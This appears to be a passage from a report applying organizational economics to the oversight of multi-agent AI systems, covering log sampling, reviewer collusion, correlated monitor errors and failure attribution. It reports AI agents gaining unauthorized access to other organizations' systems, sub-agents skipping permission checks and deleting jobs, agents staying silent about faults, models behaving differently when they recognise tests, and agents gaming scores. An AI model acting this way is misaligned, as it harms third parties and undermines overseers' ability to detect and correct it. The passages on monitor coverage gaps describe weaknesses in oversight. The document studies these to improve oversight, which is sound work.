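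Qian and colleagues support the model with historical cases. China began its farm reforms in a few of its more than 2,000 counties in the late 1970s. About 14% of rural households were farming for themselves by 1980, and over 98% by 1984. The Soviet Union launched its own land reform nationwide in 1989, and a farm there that wanted to switch from grain to vegetables had to deal with at least nine ministries. The U-form did better in steel, where changes were more predictable. Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons to 102 million in 20 years, while Chinese output rose from a similar level to 61.6 million in the same length of time. These cases fit the model, but the two countries differed in many other ways, and the researchers judged in hindsight how uncertain each reform had been.

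The M-form's advantage in trials is probably smaller for AI organizations than in the model. Qian and colleagues also consider a U-form that tries a change on one product across all its functions. They show that this can be better than a full-scale change when both λ and the chance of success are low. But they consider it unrealistic, partly because both products may use the same equipment and partly because the top manager would have to handle the trial and ordinary work at once. A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by starting a second copy of each specialized agent, and a second orchestrator, for the trial product, which in effect creates a temporary division.

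A trial can still mislead. If the unchanged division reads the trial division's records, it may pick up the drift and stop being a useful standard. A short trial would miss drift that appears only late in a long task. The comparison would also miss drift already present in both divisions, because it shows only the effect of the change.

### How a division can hide misconduct

Self-contained divisions are easy to compare, but they can also keep their problems from headquarters. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes how this happened in the bank's retail division, the Community Bank. Employees there had sold customers products they did not need and opened accounts without their permission. The bank's independent directors investigated with the help of a law firm.

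Wells Fargo gave its divisions a great deal of freedom, which managers summed up as "run it like you own it." The Community Bank's leaders set sales goals that they expected only half of its regions to meet. Risk managers inside each division answered mainly to the head of that division, and the bank's chief risk officer depended on the Community Bank's own risk officer for information. According to the directors, that officer and the division's head kept the board from learning how many employees had been dismissed for improper sales.

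In May 2015, a board committee heard that the Community Bank had dismissed 230 employees. The committee had asked for the division's total but did not receive it. A year later, another committee received accurate figures of 1,327 dismissals in 2014 and 960 in 2015. The board learned only in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years.

Other evidence was available earlier. The share of new accounts in which customers had put more than a trivial amount of money fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggested that many customers did not want the accounts. But an overseer who watched only the bank's main measure of sales success, the number of products per customer, would have seen almost no sign of the problem. When consultants later removed all the accounts that had never received money, the measure changed by at most 0.02 in any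 quarter, for example from 6.16 to 6.14.

Comparing regions would have helped in part. By September 2012, customers had put money into only 71% of new accounts in Florida, compared with 77% in the division as a whole. But the division's own figure had fallen too, so a region could look normal while doing much worse than in 2005, much as with common drift.

The bank ranked its regions against one another by sales in daily and monthly reports, and witnesses told the investigators that these rankings increased the pressure to sell. Some employees also manipulated the measures of quality by moving money into new accounts themselves, or by entering false telephone numbers so that the bank could not survey dissatisfied customers. Developers should be careful about rewarding AI agents for outperforming one another, because the agents may learn to improve their scores instead of their work.

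The directors who ran the investigation had an interest in its outcome. A shareholder advisory firm had recommended voting against all four of them, and their report appeared two weeks before the shareholders' meeting. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticizes the report as nominally independent but produced in-house. The report's claim that managers misinformed the board therefore deserves some caution. The figures for dismissals and accounts are less open to this objection.

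In Williamson's terms, Wells Fargo had the divisions of an M-form without a general office strong enough to monitor them. The directors came to a similar conclusion, and in 2016 the bank moved 4,100 risk employees from its business units to the central risk organization. An AI organization could divide its work by product but keep oversight central. Headquarters would control the logs and choose who summarizes them, and a division's orchestrator could not change the logs or the choice of summarizer. Central oversight should be easier than in a bank, because software can copy every division's logs to headquarters automatically.

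Central records reveal a pattern only if someone combines them. Wells Fargo's human resources systems contained a great deal of information about improper sales, but the bank had no way to consolidate it. Its lawyers and investigators dealt with complaints one at a time, so they missed the pattern.

### Faults that lie between functions

In a U-form, headquarters has to bring the functions together, so no single department can run a whole business out of headquarters' sight. The danger is that a fault may involve two functions without either recognizing it. General Motors is an example, even though it was the model M-form, because specialists in different parts of the vehicle designed its cars.

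The ignition switch in some GM cars could slip out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. An internal investigation quoted by GM Authority (2014) found that engineers did not understand the effect on the airbags and therefore treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience." According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), nobody in the company saw it as a safety problem for 11 years. GM acknowledged more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths.

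General Motors had a committee that was supposed to catch such problems. It included engineers from across the vehicle so that they could recognize when an issue affected other functions, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* by Valukas (2014), the lawyer who led the investigation. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes the finding that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees." Bringing specialists together evidently did not help, since none of them connected the switch to the airbags.

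A drifted agent in a U-form could cause a similar fault without changing anything in its own department's results. Suppose one agent chooses the size of each truck body, and another normally reads that choice and selects an engine to match. The second agent then stops reading the body sizes and picks engines at random from the usual range. Its engines have the same average size and variation as before, so the detection score from the engine department's records is zero. But an overseer who compared each engine with its body would immediately notice that the engines no longer fit.

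An overseer of a U-form should therefore test the assembled product. Such a test would also have exposed the faulty ranking code in Shen and colleagues' news task. An M-form makes this kind of fault less likely, because one agent or a small group handles the whole product. But if that group has drifted, its documentation and code may match and both be wrong.

### Whether the M-form improved control in practice

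Economists have tested the M-form mainly by looking at profits. Armour and Teece (1978), in *Organizational Structure and Economic Performance*, studied petroleum firms from 1955 to 1973. Firms that had adopted the M-form were more profitable while it was spreading through the industry, but not after it had finished spreading.

Armour and Teece regard this as support for Williamson's theory, in which the M-form keeps managers closer to the firm's goals. The pattern fits early adopters gaining an advantage that others later copied, but it could also mean that well-run firms were quicker to adopt a new idea. Armour and Teece call for further studies to test whether the result applies more generally.

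Profit is also an indirect measure of control, and an even weaker measure of whether an overseer could detect misconduct. The leaders of Wells Fargo's Community Bank faced little scrutiny partly because the unit had a long record of strong financial results. AI organizations allow a more direct test than human firms do. A developer could give the same tasks to a U-form and an M-form running on the same model, place a drifted agent in each, and measure how often an overseer finds it when given the same reading time.

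## Checking the work: sampling, reviewers and logs

Reading time is as scarce in real AI organizations as it would be in that experiment. Software can record everything that agents read and write, but somebody has to read the records to find any problems in them. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which prompted Anthropic to search the transcripts it had already stored. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's real systems.

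### The cost of reading

In the Fermat run, each agent wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour on average. A person reading 250 words a minute reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, so keeping up with a single agent would take three or four people reading without a break.

Most overseers can therefore read only a sample. Suppose an organization completes 5,000 episodes of work a day, drift shows in 5 of them, and the overseer reads 50 at random. Each drifted episode has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of reading at least one that day is

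1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Over 30 days there are 150 drifted episodes, and the chance of catching at least one rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. On average the overseer waits 20 days to catch the first, during which the organization produces about 100 drifted episodes.

These figures assume that the overseer always recognizes drift. An overseer who recognizes it half the time has only a 53% chance of catching it within 30 days. Wrongly suspecting 2% of sound episodes would also produce about 30 false alarms a month, while the samples would contain only one or two drifted episodes.

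Random reading works much better against common drift. If every agent has drifted and the drift shows in one episode in ten, a single day's sample will almost certainly include an example. For isolated drift, the overseer can do better than random reading by checking agents in rotation. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has drifted and the drift shows in all five of its daily episodes. Reading one episode from each of 50 agents a day covers the whole organization in 20 days. The average time to detection falls to about ten days and is never longer than 20.

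Another option is to have a language model read everything. If the 5,000 episodes average 400,000 tokens each, a day's log is two billion tokens, about the output of the whole Fermat run. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading it once costs $16,000, a fifth of what the agents' output cost to generate. The model could read 50 episodes for $160, while people would need 1,000 hours to read them. A cheaper model might miss more.

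The cost rises steeply if the monitor reads each step along with all the earlier ones. An agent that takes 100 steps of 4,000 tokens each produces a log that costs $3.20 to read once. Rereading the whole history at every step uses about 20 million tokens and costs about $160, before any discount for repeated text.

Automated reading also requires someone to deal with the alarms. If the monitor flags 90% of drifted episodes and 2% of sound ones, it produces four or five real alarms and about 100 false ones a day. A second monitor that keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones would reduce this to about four real and five false, provided its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's.

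### How much Anthropic's monitors read

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates that Anthropic reported for monitoring its own staff's use of AI from February to July 2026. The monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes that 150 faults each show in one call to a model and that the monitor samples calls at random.

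| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Chance of reading at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | over 99% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | over 99% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | 26% |
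| All other traffic | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 3% |

According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%. A long episode contains many calls, so even at this rate the monitor has a fair chance of reading some of it (63% for an episode of 500 calls). But the part it reads may be harmless even if the episode went wrong elsewhere.

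A second stage removed false alarms and left about 50 trajectories (records of runs) for researchers to read each week. Speed matters as well as coverage. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an incident. A monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

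In one incident at Anthropic described in the blog post, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the sub-agents only because of the damage. The company believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no log to confirm this.

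Missing log entries can also be mistaken for an absence of problems. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-safety filters for 11 months for contractors who gave feedback on its models, affecting 133 million exchanges. The setting also stopped the software from recording what the filters would have flagged, so anyone counting flags would have seen none. Anthropic had kept transcripts, however, and found no evidence of concerning misuse when a model checked them later. An overseer should therefore track how many episodes the monitors read, as well as how many they flag.

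These rates are out of date. Anthropic reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Two of the monitoring streams in the table include the model's written reasoning, which may not closely match what the agent does. Rein observes that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in agents' reasoning and logs. That is encouraging, but incidents that left no evidence are the least likely to become known.

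In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, Opus 4.6's reasoning was often more candid than the work it submitted. But in the traces that Cemri and colleagues collected, acting against stated reasoning was among the most common failures. Reading an agent's reasoning therefore cannot replace checking its actions. A mismatch between the two is itself a sign of trouble, as it was in Krishnan's simulated company.

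An agent's written reasoning may be especially useful for detecting drift that the agent has not noticed. An agent that has come to treat a literature review as its main goal has no motive to hide this, and may write that it is perfecting the review. The overseer still has to compare that sentence with the original instruction, because it will look sensible on its own.

Training can make reasoning less informative. If the process that grades a model also sees its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns good grades. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic disclosed exposing its models' reasoning to such pressure "quite a lot." Anthropic later added a monitor to its training environments, modified to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

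Customers may not receive a model's original reasoning. Anthropic summarizes its models' reasoning by default to stop competitors from training models on Claude's outputs. With Fable 5, it also had a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that agents wrote between actions, according to the blog post. A firm that runs its agents on such a model has only a summary of the reasoning, even if it keeps everything it receives. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal reader could never detect drift better from that summary than from the original.

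### Checks that agents can predict

Random checks also help when the people or agents being checked might behave better under observation. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that loss of control may limit a firm's size if employees know when they are being monitored. If they cannot tell, the number of levels in the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size.

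For example, suppose each superior can watch a given subordinate half the time, and everyone works only as much as they must. If subordinates know when someone is watching, managers in the first layer work half the time. They also supervise only during that half, so the second layer is watched, and works, a quarter of the time, and the third layer works an eighth of the time. The loss compounds as in Williamson's formula, with α equal to 0.5.

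Now suppose subordinates cannot tell when someone is watching. Slacking for an hour carries a 50% risk of being caught, so they work all the time if the penalty is more than twice what they gain by slacking. Managers who work all the time also supervise properly, so the next layer faces the same 50% risk and adding layers no longer weakens supervision.

Calvo and Wellisz also give a reason for paying higher layers more even when everyone is equally able. In their example, a manager who stops supervising affects everyone below, so the firm gains more from keeping that manager honest. AI agents aren't paid, but by the same reasoning an overseer should check orchestrators more closely than sub-agents.

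The result applies only partly to AI agents. It concerns people who weigh the risk of discovery, so it applies most directly to an agent that hides its aim and would lose something it values if caught, such as the chance to keep pursuing that aim. An agent that has drifted without noticing behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, so any inspection of typical tasks can give a fair picture of its work.

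If a model can distinguish tests before deployment from real use, those tests are the most predictable inspections, and good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe." The evaluation group METR raised a similar concern in its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, warning that this awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

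Reading logs of real work avoids much of this problem. The overseer can choose which episodes to read after the agents have finished, so nothing in the task can reveal the choice. The overseer can also safely check the agents in rotation if they never learn the schedule. A human supervisor walking through a factory cannot inspect yesterday's work this way, so Calvo and Wellisz's condition should be easier to meet in AI organizations. Leaving whole categories of work unread gives up some of this advantage, because agents may recognize those categories.

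### Reviewers who stay silent

Finding a fault helps only if the reviewer reports it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organization with a principal, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence about the worker's productivity, and can hide it by claiming to have found nothing, but cannot forge it. If the evidence would hurt the worker, the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor, with money or favours, to hide it.

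The principal can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. If a report would cost the worker 10, the reward must be at least 10, so evidence worth only 8 to the principal is not worth buying. The possibility of collusion can therefore make supervision less useful even if no bribe is ever paid. Tirole concludes that coalitions within a hierarchy may considerably reduce supervision and communication.

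Training can give AI agents a shared interest in not reporting faults, even though they have no money to offer one another. Suppose a developer rewards a worker and its reviewer together whenever the team finishes a task. A reviewer that reports a fault delays the finish and lowers its own reward, much like someone turning down a bribe. The agents that Zarov and colleagues trained also shared one reward, which may help explain why they became less likely to report trouble to humans.

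Tirole's remedy would be to reward the reviewer separately for the faults it finds. This depends on his assumption that nobody can forge evidence. A language model rewarded for every fault it names could learn to invent faults, so the developer should reward it only for faults that someone can confirm, such as a test that fails when anybody runs it.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor in advance not to look. An overseer with logs can easily catch a reviewer that never looked, because the log shows that it approved the work without opening the files. This check would also catch a reviewer that was merely careless or overloaded, including some of those in Shen and colleagues' software teams who approved tickets after running only existing tests. A reviewer that looked and kept quiet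 is harder to catch, because the overseer has to compare what the reviewer read with what it reported.

In the survey *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, Mookherjee (2006) notes that collusion among subordinates typically widens the range of cases in which delegation works as well as any other arrangement. One intuition is that a principal gains less by dealing with subordinates separately if they will coordinate privately anyway. But this result is about how well the organization performs. An overseer who lets a team arrange its own reviews also loses an independent source of evidence about the team.

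### Approvals in series and in parallel

Even honest reviewers make mistakes, and the rule for combining their verdicts determines which mistakes get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every layer approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, even after others have rejected it.

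If each reviewer approves a given kind of work with probability p and they judge independently, two reviewers in series approve it with probability p². Two in parallel approve it with probability

p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p²

Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of sound work and 20% of faulty work, and 10 of every 100 pieces are faulty. In the table, a second or third reviewer reads a piece only if their verdict could change the outcome.

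| Rule | Sound work approved | Faulty work approved | Reviews per 100 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% | 100 |
| Both of two must approve | 81% | 4% | 183 |
| Either of two may approve | 99% | 36% | 117 |
| Two of three must approve | 97% | 10% | 219 |

Leaving aside the effort of reviewing, requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one if releasing a faulty piece does more than about five times as much harm as holding back a sound one. This threshold rises as faults become rarer, reaching about 56 times if one piece in 100 is faulty. Drift is presumably rare in a sound organization, so a second approval is hard to justify for routine work but easy to justify before an agent issues a large payment or deletes a customer's data.

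The committee of three is better than a single reviewer on both counts, but needs more than twice as many reviews. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs such gains against the cost of evaluation to find the best committee size and the best number of votes to require. A model can review work for far less money than a person can, so AI organizations should be able to justify larger committees than human firms, if the members' errors are independent.

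An organization can also have parallel approvals without intending to. Suppose every piece of work needs one approval, but an agent can resubmit rejected work unchanged to a fresh copy of the reviewer. If the copies' verdicts vary independently, a faulty piece with a 20% chance of approval on each attempt has a 67% chance of being approved within five attempts. The organization chart still shows a single reviewer, so an overseer should count rejections as well as approvals, and the reviewer should see the earlier verdicts on the same work.

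### Reviewers that miss the same faults

The table assumes independent errors. If two reviewers each miss a fraction q of faults and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a given fault is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults (q = 20%) and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault 4% of the time. If their misses correlate at 0.5, this rises to 12%, and the second reviewer misses 60% of the faults the first missed, instead of 20%.

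A fully independent second reviewer that missed 60% of faults would do as well as the correlated one, because 20% of 60% is also 12%. A crude check that works differently, such as a script that compares every payment with a list of approved ones, can therefore add as much as a second copy of an excellent model.

More copies may not help much. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults, and their errors are correlated because they all reach the same verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Two reviewers together miss 12% of faults, three miss 10.4%, and no number of reviewers misses fewer than 10%. Sah (1991) discusses an engineering theorem by Moore and Shannon, which shows that a system can become completely reliable even though its components are not. Sah objects that this requires infinitely many components, and so infinite cost. Errors correlated in this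 way would prevent complete reliability even with infinitely many reviewers.

Language models' errors are far from independent, but Kim and colleagues measured the overlap only on questions that both models got wrong, so their figure can't be used as ρ. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models' forecasts, which are closer to a usable value. If reviewers' misses were that closely correlated, two reviewers who each missed 20% would together miss 16% or 17%. But forecasting errors may be more alike than reviewing errors, especially if the reviewers look at different evidence.

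Anthropic's two monitors ran on Claude models and reviewed the work of other Claude models, so they probably shared some blind spots with the models they reviewed. Even without a shared blind spot, a reviewer that has drifted in the same direction as the worker may detect a fault and rate it as good work.

By planting known faults, an organization can measure how often two reviewers miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 20 of 100 planted faults, they should miss about 4 of the same faults if their errors are independent and about 12 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what form drift will take.

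When no faults have been planted, reviewers who tend to miss the same faults can look more thorough than they are. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both, and inspectors can estimate the number of faults the same way. Suppose a program has 50 faults and two independent reviewers each find 40, with 32 in common. Multiplying 40 by 40 and dividing by 32 gives the correct total of 50. The reviewers found 48 different faults between them, so the overseer can infer that about two remain. If their misses correlate at 0.5, they have 36 faults in common and the estimate falls to about 44. They also found 44 different faults between them, so the overseer would conclude that none remain when there are six.

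Giving reviewers different evidence probably reduces the correlation between them more than giving them different names or roles. One might read the code without its documentation, another might run the program, and a third might compare the result with the principal's original request.

### What outside reviewers can see

Outsiders who judge a developer's monitoring usually depend on the developer's own account of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers, who work at METR, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate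 for confidently ruling out misalignment."

They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because an assessment that would produce the same reassuring result whether or not the risk was higher has a detection score close to zero, however carefully people carry it out.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omissions therefore gave outsiders too favourable a picture. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. Readers can therefore be fairly sure what METR concluded, though they cannot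 examine the withheld examples.

Reviewers can get more access without the public getting more evidence. METR had much closer access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research rather than monitoring. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

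According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff were getting almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. If that access includes the monitoring logs, METR could draw its own random sample of agents' work and estimate how much the monitors miss, instead of relying on Anthropic's description of them.

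## Tracing faults and assigning accountability

An overseer can sample logs to estimate how often an AI organization goes wrong. To fix a problem, somebody also has to find out which agent, instruction or tool caused it. If the organization has harmed anyone, a person or a company has to answer for the harm.

### When only the joint result is visible

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams in which nobody can observe how hard each member works. He proved that if the members always divide exactly what they produce among themselves, no rule for dividing it makes everyone work efficiently.

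Suppose that four people each add one unit of output for every unit of effort, and that an effort of e costs a member e²/2. The team gains from more effort until the cost of a little more equals the output it adds, so each member should choose an effort of 1. If they share the output equally, each member receives only a quarter of any extra output and stops at an effort of 1/4. The team's output minus the cost of effort is then 0.875 instead of 2. Unequal shares cannot solve the problem, because every member would have to receive all of any extra output to choose an effort of 1.

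Holmström's solution was to bring in an outsider who keeps the output if the team falls short. If each member receives 1 when output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise, each does best to choose an effort of 1 as long as the others do. The scheme punishes every member when one is at fault, so nobody needs to find out who it was.

AI agents draw no wages, so they have no output to divide. Rewards in training are not scarce either, so a developer can credit every agent with the whole team's success, though the developer then cannot tell which agent's actions produced it. Holmström's starting assumption, that nobody can infer individual contributions from the joint result, still applies. If ten similar agents each contribute a number to a total and the total is far too low, an overseer may be almost certain that one of them has drifted and still have no reason to suspect one more than another.

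An AI organization could use a form of collective punishment by replacing all ten agents with fresh copies. This is easy, and it removes drift that exists only in one agent's context, provided the new agents do not read that agent's records. It would not help if the original instruction was at fault or if all the copies share the drift.

### Finding the agent and the step

Logs contain much more than the joint result. Failure attribution means working out from a log which agent caused a failure and at which step. Who&When, the first benchmark for this in teams of language-model agents, consists of 184 logs of failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. When it appeared in 2025, the best methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%.

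Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the decisive step in a failed run. To create training data, they had another model propose a correction to each step of a failed run, starting with the first, and reran the remaining steps after each correction. They labeled a step decisive if it was the earliest one whose correction made the run succeed. They also inserted errors into successful runs. In one of their examples, a model without this training attributed a failed sales analysis to a program that crashed at step 6, but another agent had already retrieved a file with the wrong date at step 2.

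Newer methods follow the flow of information more explicitly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one log, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five shared films instead of six. The table contained the missing film, so the assistant, not the browsing agent, had made the decisive error.

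General-purpose models have also improved. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models by simply asking them to find the mistake. The table includes the results for Claude Opus 5. Logs average 29 steps for hand-designed teams and 9 for automatically designed ones.

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
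|---|---|---|---|
| Best original methods, 2025 | Who&When, all | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer, 2025 | Who&When, hand-designed teams | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| AgenTracer, 2025 | Who&When, automatically designed teams | 63.7% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Who&When, hand-designed teams | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Who&When, automatically designed teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| DeFA, 2026 | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
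| DeFA, 2026 | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The Opus 5 percentages imply test sets of only 28 and 63 logs, so small differences mean little. The much higher scores on Who&When Pro partly reflect how it was built. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then injected a failure, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) adds that *Who&When Pro* kept only the errors that turned a success into a failure. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but an inserted error may stand out more than one that arises naturally.

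Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step, partly because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents in the logs from hand-designed teams. On those logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in 6.9%. A judge therefore "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason," and a developer who acted on such a judgment would probably fix the wrong thing.

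The internal activations of some models seem to contain more information about faults than the models' answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of small models reading the logs. On the shorter logs, a probe on one model found the decisive step in 47.6% of cases, while the model itself named it in at most 14.3% when asked. An overseer with access to a model's internals may therefore trace faults better than one who can only ask questions.

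Even an unreliable tracer can expose an agent that keeps causing failures. Suppose one of six agents causes half of all failures and the other five cause a tenth each. The tracer names the right agent 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. After 50 failures, it will have named the failure-prone agent about 19 times and each of the others about 6 times. A single verdict is weak evidence, but together the verdicts clearly show which agent causes the most failures. This would not work if the tracer's mistakes were systematic, for example if it tended to name whichever agent spoke last.

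### Fuller records and reruns

Most of the logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not what it read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that at least 21% of them contain too little information to attribute the failure reliably. They collected 220 failures along with the agents' inputs, tool records and configurations. A tracer given all of this information found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and configurations, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Letting the tracer rerun the system from the steps it suspected raised its step accuracy to 33%.

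These figures come from tests in which the tracer knew the correct answer to the task, but overseers of real work often do not know it. Still, the comparison is a good argument for storing what agents read. If a sub-agent issues a payment, an overseer cannot tell from its output alone whether it ignored a limit or never received one.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading logs has a more basic weakness, because even a complete log does not show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. In a collection of attacks on AI agents they examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through the responses of online services. But the collection's designers had placed the attack there in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share is not evidence that those responses are especially vulnerable.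 By the same reasoning, an agent that takes most of the steps will appear in most of the failures, even if it did not cause them.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose rerunning the work from a saved point, changing only the part of the history that may have caused the failure. They cite one such comparison, in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when the experimenters supplied a correct version of the code before each bug, but 36.5% when the agents had to build on their own earlier work. Almost half of the later failures came from inherited code, so blaming whoever was working when the program broke would often be unfair.

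A run restored from a saved point may not match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not record how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, all the differences disappeared.

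No language model took part in this test. The final grades were the same throughout, so anyone who compared only results would have missed the mismatch. An overseer should first rerun the episode without changing anything and check that the rerun matches the original. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. In that case, the overseer needs several reruns with the change and several without it.

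### Failures with more than one cause

Experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who marked every faulty step in 289 logs disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the agents to search the web before writing any code, while another would accept either order. The paper recommends ranking steps by how many experts fault them. It also argues that earlier benchmarks, which accept only one answer, understate how well language models find faulty steps.

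Agreement can be much higher when annotators have to pick the earliest mistake that led to the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement scores of 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming runs averaging 120 steps, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Annotators may agree even less on the long runs of real AI organizations.

Some disagreements are about responsibility, and a better log would not settle them. Suppose a researcher agent invents a figure and a verifier agent approves it. The researcher is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because correcting its step would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the verifier, because its job was to catch such errors and it had the last chance to do so. An organization should choose its rule before a failure occurs, because the rule determines which agent it retrains or replaces.

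Searching for a single decisive step also doesn't work when either of two errors would be enough to cause the failure. If two agents each put a false figure in a report, correcting one still leaves the report wrong, so neither error counts as decisive. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses only logs with a single error, and *Who&When Pro* injects one error per run. High scores on these tests are therefore little evidence that a tracer could handle common drift, in which many agents make the same error. The benchmarks also start with runs already known to have failed, whereas an agent that has drifted but still passes every check leaves no known failure to trace.

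The fault can also lie outside the agent. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) sorts failures into nine categories, including the agent, the authority it received, its environment, the evaluator and the organization's governance. If an AI travel agent proposes a purchase above its spending limit and a safeguard blocks it, the fault is mainly the agent's. If nobody told the system about a rule on accessible travel, the fault may lie in the system's description of the world, and several people may have contributed to the omission.

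### Many hands at General Motors

In a 1980 article, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson preferred to judge people by what they contributed, and to excuse them only if they could not reasonably have known or done better. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and could control, and blaming the whole group, because that lets individuals escape responsibility.

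In the 2014 inquiry into the General Motors ignition switch, witnesses told Valukas that they had raised the problem and proposed solutions that got no further than a committee. Valukas could not establish who had made the decisions, and concluded that "No single person owned any decision." His report described the "GM salute", employees' name for crossing their arms and pointing outward at others, and the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

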